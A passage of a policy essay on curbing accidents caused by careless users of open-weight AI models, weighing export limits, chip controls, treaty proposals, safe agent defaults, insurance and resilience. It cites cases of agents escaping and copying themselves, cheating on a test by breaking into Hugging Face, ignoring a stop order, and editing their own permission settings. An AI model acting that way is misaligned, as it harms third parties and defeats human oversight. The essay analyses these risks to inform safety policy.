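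China might restrict its own developers anyway. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a system taking shape in which companies could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. But *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that President Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. Moonshot was still publishing weights in November. A model confined to China would also remain available to careless people there, and an agent that escaped could still spread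 to other countries.

Whoever decides whether to release a model also has to guess what it will be able to do later. One commenter gave Llama-3-405B as an example and concluded that a limit on releases should depend on how much computing power went into a model and how well it predicts text, because both set a rough ceiling on what others can get it to do. Another commenter replied that such a limit would come too late for models like Llama 3 and would hold back many models that never become dangerous.

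### Preventing theft and distillation

Neither the student nor the fraud-software firm would steal a company's weights, but both might download weights that somebody else had stolen. In early 2023 Meta shared a Llama model with selected researchers, and within a week somebody had posted it on the forum 4chan.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think companies should be able to keep out well-resourced terrorists and insiders who believe everyone should have the weights. They consider protection against the most capable governments implausible, because it could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. Their security target seems about right for preventing accidents, since a government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, while an insider acting on principle would give it to everyone.

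A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, says every AI company uses this technique, called distillation, often on its own models. A ban would be unenforceable because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. But companies can make copying harder. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, a way to extract the model's reasoning.

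Such defences seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. Fedasiuk expects such measures to slow Chinese developers but not stop them, because they also do serious research of their own. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

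### Taking down modified models

Hosting sites could refuse to carry models with their safeguards removed. This would mainly affect people who want a ready-made model, such as the fraud-software firm's customers, who might never have removed the safeguards themselves.

The checking looks manageable if sites focus on models whose safeguards have been removed. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, too many to examine by hand. But 10a Labs found only about 338 new original modifications a month that removed safeguards, or 11 a day. An automatic test could pick out many of them, since models modified this way comply with far more unsafe requests than ordinary ones.

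The same test would miss a model that had become deceptive after training on bad advice but still refused to help criminals. Such a model may be more likely to cause an accident. Many uploaders label their models as lacking safeguards, but they would stop if the label led to removal. Copies would move to file-sharing networks and sites in other countries. Anyone who already had the original model could use free software to remove its refusals again.

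Restrictions on hosting would matter more for the largest models. Few people own the sixteen or so data-centre chips that Kimi K3 needs, so most small users depend on a company to run it for them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests that the US Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models. The department used these powers in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and in 2025 against Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. But the article predicts that an outright ban on the models would fail, because the government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

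### Controlling chips and cloud computing

Chips are easier to control than weights because nobody can copy them over the internet and few companies make them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names each buyer, and buyers would report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its location from how long signals take to reach it, and switch itself off in a country where it isn't allowed.

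The United States has also begun to control rented chips. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad. If Moonshot loses access to this computing power entirely, the gap between its major releases could grow from the usual six months to a year or more, according to people who spoke to The Business Times.

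If a company released a model every year instead of every six months, defenders' average lead time would grow by only three months, assuming each new model was as close to the frontier as before. The company's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. In the earlier example, where defenders needed nine months to prepare and had six, the extra three months would remove the whole exposed period.

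Other developers could fill the gap, though. Amazon's Ergo was only about six months behind the frontier in early December, and the rule does not restrict Amazon. If Chinese companies stopped publishing altogether and Amazon kept its pace, the lag would rise to about six months and stay there.

Chip controls may also encourage open releases, which they are supposed to delay. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes an expert named Chan, who argues that a shortage of chips makes open release more attractive. A company that can't serve every customer itself can still gain influence if others run its model.

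None of this affects the student, who needs only one rented chip and can give the cloud company a real name and bank card. Chip controls address careless followers who train models, and affect hobbyists only by delaying when models become available to them.

### Policing possession

Once a dangerous model is public, the only way to deny people access is to remove the copies in circulation. The early-2025 essay argues that this is unlikely to work. Decades of laws against pirated films and software have not prevented widespread piracy, and images of child sexual abuse remain available in most countries despite severe penalties. To do better with AI models in a short time, governments would probably need harsh punishments and intensive surveillance. The essay does not recommend these measures, but describes them as a warning to people who assume that governments can simply ban open models when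 they need to.

The comparison with piracy fits small models best. A compressed copy of Qwen3.6-27B is about the size of a high-definition film. Running Kimi K3 takes a rack of expensive chips, so investigators could look for the hardware rather than copies of the model.

Bostrom considers the extreme version in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could have made a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, for example, laws and treaties would not have been enough, because somebody among billions of people would have done it.

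Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued research will eventually produce a technology that makes devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things almost everyone opposes or solve the hardest problems of global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy the world.

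One remedy is what Bostrom calls a high-tech panopticon. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would check the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers would step in when it found any. Bostrom warns that such a system could make a permanent tyranny possible, and he does not propose building it now, but he asks whether people would still reject it if the alternative were the end of civilisation.

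His example depends on a few people who want destruction. Accidents require no such motive, so many more people could cause one. But people who don't know they are doing anything dangerous don't hide it, so a much less intrusive system might find them. A cloud company that noticed an agent scanning other people's networks could find the student without filming anybody.

### Two plans and three careless actors

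*Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly about relations between states, but one chapter covers what Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation, which is aimed at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The great powers can deter one another with threats, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what they can do. Besides security for chips and weights, the chapter proposes safeguards on the models that companies offer to the public, with identity checks for customers who want sensitive abilities. It also suggests an international ban on publishing models above a dangerous level of ability, such as that of an expert virologist.

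A careless person would pass nearly all of these checks. The company of two hundred people is a legitimate buyer of chips, and the student is who they claim to be. Only the ban on releases applies regardless of the user's motives. As its example suggests, the ban is mainly about weapons, so it might still allow a model that was poor at virology but very good at breaking into computers.

The chapter's short discussion of loss of control assumes a careful developer. Hendrycks and colleagues say current methods can control individual systems reasonably well "as long as developers carefully and thoroughly apply them", a condition that careless followers don't meet.

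Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They believe that anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods, however careful, endangers everyone. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore treats any training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's motives or claims.

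The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Further training of existing models could use up to 10²³. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Members would also ban research that makes AI more capable. They would pressure countries outside the agreement, first with export controls and sanctions and then with stronger measures if necessary.

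The limits on chips and training support each other. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed, so they need about a week to reach the lower training limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the higher limit of 10²⁴. A hobbyist would be unlikely to cross either limit by accident, and somebody trying to cross the higher one in secret would have to keep the chips running for those two years.

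| | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The company of two hundred people | May buy chips and train; may not publish a model above the danger line | May not train anything above 10²⁴ operations |
| The student with the web shop | May run any published model | May run any published model on up to sixteen H100s |
| The fraud-software firm | May modify any published model | May modify any published model, using up to 10²³ operations |

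The agreement would be far stricter for the follower, since even training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the computing power allowed. It would barely restrict the other two. By the earlier estimate, the fraud-software firm's fine-tuning of K3 would use about 1/80,000 of the computing power allowed. The chip limit doesn't rule out running K3 either, because it measures speed rather than memory, and the sixteen 141-gigabyte chips that can run K3 are about as fast as sixteen H100s. A careless owner with about half a million dollars could run the model at home, unmonitored.

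Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, and their plan relies on those models being fairly safe. They warn that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more invasive. The plan therefore protects against hobbyists and people who modify models only if countries adopt it before somebody publishes such a model. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist.

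Their ban on research is meant to keep the limits from losing their effect. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen chips could finish it in a week. The ban could also slow the discovery of new ways to get more ability out of old weights. The limit on additional training would not, because this kind of work can fall far below it. If each of the thousand worked examples for Llama-3-405B had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-thousandth of the limit.

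### Would modest obstacles be enough?

Controls designed for terrorists have to withstand people who will lie, steal and wait for years, which careless people seldom do. A student who can't find a suitable open-weight model in ten minutes will probably pay for a closed one. Obstacles that would barely slow a terrorist might therefore prevent most accidents, without anything like the mass surveillance Bostrom describes.

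Some evidence suggests that convenience matters. The monthly number of new modifications that remove safeguards rose almost fourfold once modifiers could automate the work. Newer and better base models may explain part of the rise. Still, if easier tools attract that many people, making them harder to use should deter some.

Whether this would lower the risk depends on who gives up. In the earlier example, 20 of the 2,000 followers are reckless and cause most of the accidents.

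| Who gives up because of the obstacles | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 88% |
| Nine in ten of each group | 19% |
| All of the 1,980, none of the 20 | 85% |

*Illustrative figures, without containment.*

The last row describes a serious possibility. People who don't know about the danger may well give up if a site has removed the model they wanted. Those who have heard the warnings and think them foolish have a reason to look elsewhere. They may also take the fewest precautions, and one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

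People who modify models also take more initiative than the argument assumes. The fraud-software firm went to some trouble to remove the refusals, so losing one download page would hardly stop it. It wouldn't see finding another source as evasion, because its business is legitimate and the model it has doesn't do the job.

The most serious weakness is that careless people can use what determined people supply. Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards and package the result so that it installs with a click. Piracy spread much as this could, with a few people breaking the copy protection and millions who couldn't have done so themselves downloading the files. An obstacle that deters careless people therefore works only while it also keeps skilled suppliers from making the model easy to get. That takes continuing effort against people who evade controls, but it doesn't require watching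 everyone who might download a copy.

Modest obstacles look most useful for very large models, because the hardware they need is also an obstacle and few companies can host them. These obstacles look least useful for models that run on a home computer. A small model that is harmless now may have a much more capable successor next year, so modest obstacles may not stay useful for long.

### Kimi K3 and the costs of denial

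The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 showed how quickly a plan to restrict open models attracts opponents. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that US officials had already considered several restrictions in 2025. One was to put more Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have barred American companies from dealing with them without a licence. Another was to make American hosts of Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. Colleagues who feared the effect on innovation blocked all of these plans, but K3's release revived them.

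On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused Chinese companies of building their models on stolen technology and threatened them with sanctions. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable model. He also accused the company of using restricted chips, some of them in Thailand.

Moonshot denied the distillation. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to a lack of evidence. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have influenced K3 much. The White House then narrowed its complaint, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), treating small-scale or authorised distillation as normal and only covert, industrial-scale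 copying as theft.

China's government called the accusations baseless. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese ministry accused the United States of a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also threatened to respond to any measure that did real harm to Chinese interests, and cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut them off.

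Larger companies objected too. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes an open letter in which 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, warned against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated banning such models. By mid-October, Zhou notes, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. The chip rule followed in November.

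The dispute was mostly about intellectual property, national security and competition, and hardly about accidents. A US ban would have done little to prevent them anyway. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that everyone outside the country could still have used the models, while American researchers fell behind. It adds that Hugging Face used one of those models, GLM-5.2, in its response to the attack by OpenAI's agents. Denying access can therefore also take tools away from defenders.

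Several parties have raised the objection about concentrated power. David Sacks said the leading closed companies already formed a duopoly in revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. OpenAI's signature on the letter counts against the second part of that claim. Both sides have money at stake. Closed developers would gain customers if open models disappeared, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

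Scher and colleagues face a stronger version of the objection, because their agreement would have governments monitor chips, training runs and researchers. They accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be far worse. That answer depends on superintelligence being near and on its owners being able to control it. It gives less support to milder forms of denial, such as taking down modified models, which need a separate defence.

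Countries other than the United States and China would lose the most independence. A hospital in Kenya or a university in Brazil can now run a downloaded model without anyone's permission. If the United States and China both kept their best models private, such institutions would have to rent access from one of them, at a price and on terms that could change. If only Beijing did this, The Straits Times expects costs to rise for many businesses that use Chinese models. Under the draft agreement, countries that declined to join would also lose access to large groups of AI chips. The two countries furthest ahead would write the rules, and the governments most affected would have little say in them, even though a global ban could not work without their help.

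## What can reduce carelessness without denying access?

People who already have a capable model can still become more careful with it, and everyone else can prepare for their mistakes. AI Safety Fundamentals gives four reasons why a well-meaning organisation might deploy a dangerous system, and suggests corresponding remedies.

| Why they deploy it | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Misjudgment: they wrongly conclude that the system is safe | Awareness: inform them about the risks |
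| Winner-take-all competition: whoever comes second gets nothing | Sharing: the leaders commit to sharing the gains |
| Externalities: other people bear most of the risk | Deterrence: legal, economic or social penalties |
| Race to the bottom: they expect a rival to deploy something worse | Assurance: developers prove to one another that they aren't cutting corners |

Even a developer that fully understands the danger can get caught in a race to the bottom. It may launch early because it thinks its own system would do less harm than its rival's, and the rival may respond by taking less care.

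The problem is also worse because safety methods may arrive later than the capabilities they are meant to control, and because capabilities spread quickly. AI Safety Fundamentals suggests responding with faster safety research and nonproliferation, but nonproliferation is a form of access denial.

Sharing and assurance suit a race between large companies. The fraud-software firm and the student with the web shop aren't racing anyone, so awareness, deterrence and cheaper safety measures are more likely to influence them.

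The right remedy also depends on whether the carelessness comes from ignorance, negligence or conviction. Information could help the student, but the company of two hundred people needs precautions that take less effort and money, or stronger penalties for carelessness. A developer convinced that an accident is impossible won't fear being penalized for one, so only rules or refusals by other people are likely to restrain it.

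### Safe defaults in agent software

Information for hobbyists already exists. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), for example, is a practical guide to seven kinds of risk, written partly for students and office workers. But someone who doesn't know that an agent can be dangerous has no reason to look for a guide.

Default settings affect even people who never read them. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which analyses posts by OpenClaw users, found that owners decide at installation, rather than during a task, which files, passwords and networks an agent can reach. The installer's default settings will therefore probably stay in place.

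*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes sensible defaults in a system for scientific computing. An agent can edit files in its user's project folders without asking, but it needs approval to change files anywhere else in the user's home directory. One reason is that the agent could otherwise rewrite the settings that limit its own permissions. The same rule would be useful for OpenClaw agents, which can edit their own instruction files.

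Approval prompts are already among the most common controls in commercial agents, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But people get tired of them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 20.6 per cent of survey respondents said they approved requests by default. The study also cites a 93 per cent approval rate for prompts among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but users who approve so many may not be reading them carefully.

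*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make a sensible decision. For instance, it might show a short command that would run a long, unseen script.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well such controls work for people outside the software industry. Each of 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Yan compared three designs:

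| Design | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The user approves or denies every action | 60% |
| A model approves routine actions and passes the rest to the user | 54% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because they put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Even the best design allowed four in ten unrequested actions.

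People might be more careful at home, since the simulation lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or files, or less careful after a month of permission prompts. Either way, firm limits look more promising than asking for permission. Nothing in the simulated day required access to private information, so a default of "never" for that category would have blocked two of the seven unrequested actions without interfering with any task.

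Spending caps are a firm limit of this kind. Suppose the student's agent could spend only $50 a month unless the student raised the limit. At Palisade's prices, that would rent a data-centre chip for at most 50 hours, so an escaped copy could not pay for its computing for long. The cap has to be set on the bank card rather than in the agent's instructions, and the shop's income should go into an account the agent can't use.

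A stop control also has to work from outside the model. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting emails from her inbox and kept going after she told it to stop. A message works only if the agent obeys it, so a proper stop control ends the program and cancels the agent's passwords, which also disables any copies that rely on them. Agent software could also pause whenever its owner has not checked in for 24 hours. The student's agent would then have stopped while the student was still hiking, before its server rental ran out.

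Safe defaults help only if people keep them. OpenClaw's designers meant it to run privately on its owner's device, but *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports that about 500,000 copies were reachable from the internet in late March 2026 and that attackers could take control of more than 15,000 of them using known methods. Some owners had exposed their agents by mistake and others on purpose. Complicated controls make mistakes more likely. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* points out that OpenClaw's permission rules apply at four levels, with complex rules about which level takes priority, so owners may weaken their protection without noticing.

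A study of security complaints about OpenClaw, *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email, ...* (2026), found 521 weaknesses of 59 types. It concluded that developers should build controls into agent software rather than only recommend them. Built-in controls would protect the student but would not stop people like the makers of ChaosGPT, who switched off a safeguard that came with their software.

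### Ready-made safety

Most small developers can't afford to do safety research, but they can use research that others publish. If a larger developer had published a test for whether models switch off their logs, and a training method to correct that behaviour, the company of two hundred people might have needed four days instead of the six weeks its engineer wanted.

Developers can also publish models that already behave well, and hobbyists may prefer them. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that a system that does what its developer intends is more useful as well as safer. Even a web-shop owner who doesn't care about AI risk wants an agent that follows instructions.

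However, commercial demand won't fund all alignment work. A model that answers politely and finishes its tasks may sell just as well even if it would break into a server under pressure. Guest and colleagues therefore want governments and charities to focus on reducing large-scale risks, since companies will pay to make models useful anyway.

They also warn that some safety findings could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities, and suggest that researchers might share these only with people working on safeguards. They accept that this would often be a mistake, because it makes the findings harder to check. Restricting the findings would also keep them from careless followers, who need them most.

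Calling a model "aligned" can also create false confidence. A student who reads that label may give the model more passwords, but the label may be wrong or stop being true once somebody modifies the model. Guest and colleagues advise developers to keep the ability to change or withdraw a system after release, but developers can't do this once they have published the weights.

### The dangerous valley

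Making a system safer can increase the danger if the improvement persuades someone to launch it. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. Developers won't launch a system that is very likely to ruin them, and a very safe system does little harm. A system between these extremes can be safe enough for the developer to profit from launching it but still too dangerous for everyone else.

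Suppose a developer would earn $100 million by launching a system and would lose everything it owns, worth $500 million, if the system caused a catastrophe. Society, including the developer, would gain $1 billion from the launch and lose $100 billion in a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected result if it launches | Does it launch? | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
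| 50% | −$150 million | No | Zero |
| 10% | +$50 million | Yes | −$9 billion |
| 0.1% | +$99.5 million | Yes | +$0.9 billion |

*Illustrative figures.*

The developer launches if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent, but society benefits only if it is below 1 per cent. The valley is the range between those figures. A safety method that cuts the risk from 50 to 10 per cent leaves society $9 billion worse off, because the developer then launches a system it would otherwise have held back.

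This example assumes, as Guest and colleagues do, that the developer knows the risk, but many careless people don't. A developer that wrongly thinks its system is harmless would launch it even with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, at an expected cost to society of $49 billion. In that case, the same safety method would save society $40 billion. The valley is therefore a problem mainly with negligent developers, who accept a known risk when it looks small enough. Partial safety improvements are still worth giving to people who would have gone ahead regardless.

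To keep developers out of the valley, Guest and colleagues suggest licences for risky systems, limits on access to large amounts of computing power, and better protection of weights against theft. The last two are forms of access denial. They also mention a "Windfall Clause", a promise to redistribute profits above a very high threshold, so that developers have less to gain from risking other people's safety. The company of two hundred people would probably never earn enough for the clause to apply.

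### Liability and insurance

The most direct answer to negligence is liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of a penalty's benefit comes before any harm occurs, because people who expect to pay are more careful.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think liability suits AI better than attempts to assess every risk in advance. They also say that courts may struggle to establish what caused the harm, and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful work. Establishing the cause is a serious problem with home-built agents. Even after MJ Rathbun's owner came forward, nobody could say whether the owner, the model or the agent's edited instructions had caused the attack on Shambaugh.

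For catastrophes, a bigger weakness of liability is that nobody can pay more than they have. The developer in the example would already lose its whole $500 million if things went wrong, so making it liable for $100 billion would not change its decision. This applies even more to the student, who has less to lose.

Compulsory insurance could help, because the developer would have to pay for the risk before launching. Suppose the law required $10 billion of cover and the insurer charged exactly the expected cost. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the premium would be $1 billion, ten times what the developer hoped to earn. The developer would now launch only if the risk was below

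100 ÷ (500 + 10,000) ≈ 0.95 per cent,

where the figures are in millions of dollars. That is almost exactly the level at which society benefits, so the valley disappears.

Insurance could also restrain a developer convinced that its system is safe, because the price would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than the developer's optimistic one. The insurer would lose money if its estimate were too low. But insurers usually rely on records of past accidents, and there are none for AI catastrophes. If no insurer would offer cover, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on launching the system. A developer that publishes weights from a country without such a law could ignore the requirement.

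It would make no sense for an insurer to assess every student separately, so the company behind a popular agent program could buy cover for all its users. The insurer could require spending caps and stop controls to stay on, and users who switched them off would lose their cover. Cloud companies could refuse to run uninsured agents, but a hobbyist who ran everything at home could still avoid the arrangement.

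### Identifying agents and reporting accidents

When an agent misbehaves, the victim often can't tell whose it is. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in without knowing that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Bernardi and colleagues mention agent identifiers, activity logs and live monitoring as measures that companies offering AI applications could adopt.

A student might register an agent when installing it and receive a digital certificate, which the agent would show to the websites it used. The websites wouldn't need to know the student's name. A supplier that noticed the agent trying passwords could report the certificate, and the registry could contact the student or suspend the agent's access.

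An escaped agent could stop showing its certificate, so identification would help only if important services, such as banks and cloud companies, refused to deal with unidentified agents. Such refusals would make it harder for an escaped agent to rent a server, although it could still steal a legitimate agent's certificate or pretend to be a person. To catch agents pretending to be people, services would have to check people's identities as well, which would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy.

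Incident reports help other people avoid the same accident, and news stories are a poor substitute for them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it contains only what journalists found interesting. An agent that copied itself to a supplier's server and stopped two days later would probably not make the news, even though safety researchers would want to know about it. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to set up reporting systems and suggest that nonprofits could try them out first.

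Liability can discourage reporting. A student who might have to pay for the damage has a good reason to delete the logs and say nothing. A law could reduce the penalty for owners who report an escape within, say, a day, and increase it for those who hide one. The first hours matter most because an agent with one copy is much easier to stop than one with twenty.

### Using the lead time

Some careless people will ignore all these measures, so others also need to prepare for accidents during the lead time that Toner calls the adaptation buffer.

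Toner argues for relying on such buffers because the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. A policy aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few enormous data centres, but one aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people and cheaper equipment every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until governments had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

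Figures collected by Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the second trend. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

Since the spread can't be stopped, Toner wants defenders to use the delay. Operators of critical infrastructure could learn what attacks to expect, and software companies could build the best AI into defensive tools before attackers have anything similar. Companies that make DNA could screen orders, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

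Better forecasts lengthen a buffer by giving defenders earlier warning of a capability, and limited restrictions lengthen it by delaying the capability's spread. Toner therefore supports some access denial, provided the aim is to gain time rather than to keep the capability from people forever.

The nearest thing to a real example began in April 2026, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected defenders early access so that they could repair their software. A buffer is of little use to defenders who can't get the model, and Prakash (2026), in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, notes that India was soon seeking "fair access" to protect its own infrastructure.

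Lawfare reports that the American government then banned worldwide access to Mythos and lifted the ban at the end of June. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that such controls may draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. Those repairs may be lagging. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, concluded in December that American critical infrastructure was adopting AI faster than anyone could protect it against the resulting risks.

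### Do buffers work against accidents?

Toner was writing about terrorists and criminals, and she says she is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

Her argument applies to accidents among followers better than that suggests. A repaired server keeps out an escaped agent as well as a criminal, and a DNA company that checks its orders doesn't need to know who sent them. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should see Mythos itself as a warning about loss of control rather than misuse. Followers' systems also lag behind the frontier, so defenders may already have studied similar ones for months.

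But accidents are harder to forecast than misuse. Researchers can prepare for misuse by testing how much a model helps a novice with a known kind of attack. Preparing for an accident also requires knowing what the model would try to do when nobody has asked it to attack anything. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, a goal few defenders would have anticipated.

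The threat may also change after the buffer ends. Criminals adapt, but having to learn, recruit and avoid arrest slows them down. An escaped agent that found one server patched could try thousands of others the same night, share what worked with its copies, and perhaps move to a better model when one appeared. Defenders would then face a different system from the one they had prepared for. A buffer is therefore most useful against systems that are no more inventive than the people and software defending against them. That may well describe the first dangerous systems to reach careless owners, but it may not describe later ones.

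Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to organise the preparations. They distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who has them from adaptation, which reduces the harm that those capabilities do once they have spread. Adaptation can take effect at three stages. Here they are applied to the student's agent:

| Stage | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the dangerous action harder or more costly | Cloud companies won't rent servers to an agent unless its owner confirms |
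| Defence | Prevent the action from doing its first harm | The supplier stores its passwords securely, so the agent can't get in |
| Remedy | Limit the damage that follows | The supplier removes the copy, changes its passwords and restores its records |

None of these measures requires the student to do anything differently except confirm a rental. They also work if the student's model came from a country with no AI laws.

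Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. They call a society's capacity to keep doing this its resilience. British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, but adaptation can be slow, and societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after these were widely understood. Their example of loss of control is also gradual, with companies, governments and armies handing over important decisions to AI bit by bit, so it is less informative about an agent that escapes within days.

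### The case for resilience over nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy on resilience and reject nonproliferation. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that governments would need ever harsher measures to contain it as costs fall.

Their more interesting argument is that nonproliferation makes society brittle. If only a few companies may build powerful models, everyone depends on the same few models, and a flaw in one affects everyone who uses it. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. The 2,000 followers in the earlier example, who share one faulty base model, have the same weakness. Keeping models secret can also fail all at once if someone leaks the weights, especially if governments have neglected other defences.

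Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. Three should help whatever happens with AI: protecting institutions such as a free press, building technical expertise in government, and practical defences such as early-warning systems and incident reports. The fourth includes promoting competition through open models. They concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but cautiously recommend it for now, with readiness to change course. A change of course would affect only future open-weight releases.

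They think secure infrastructure and good cybersecurity are the main protection against misaligned systems, as they are against criminals. They also expect organisations to catch dangerous systems early, so that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get a more important job. This reasonably describes a bank or a hospital, but not the student who gave an untested agent a bank card on the first day and left.

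Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they launched a research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They treat alignment as one defence among many and call resilience "the most neglected component today". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this neglect partly to the slowness of the American government and partly to politics, since restricting AI companies is easier to justify than changing society at large.

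*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. But it accepts that the policy conclusions of the work it responds to may be right, because defenders would be in danger if they slowed down while their adversaries sped up.

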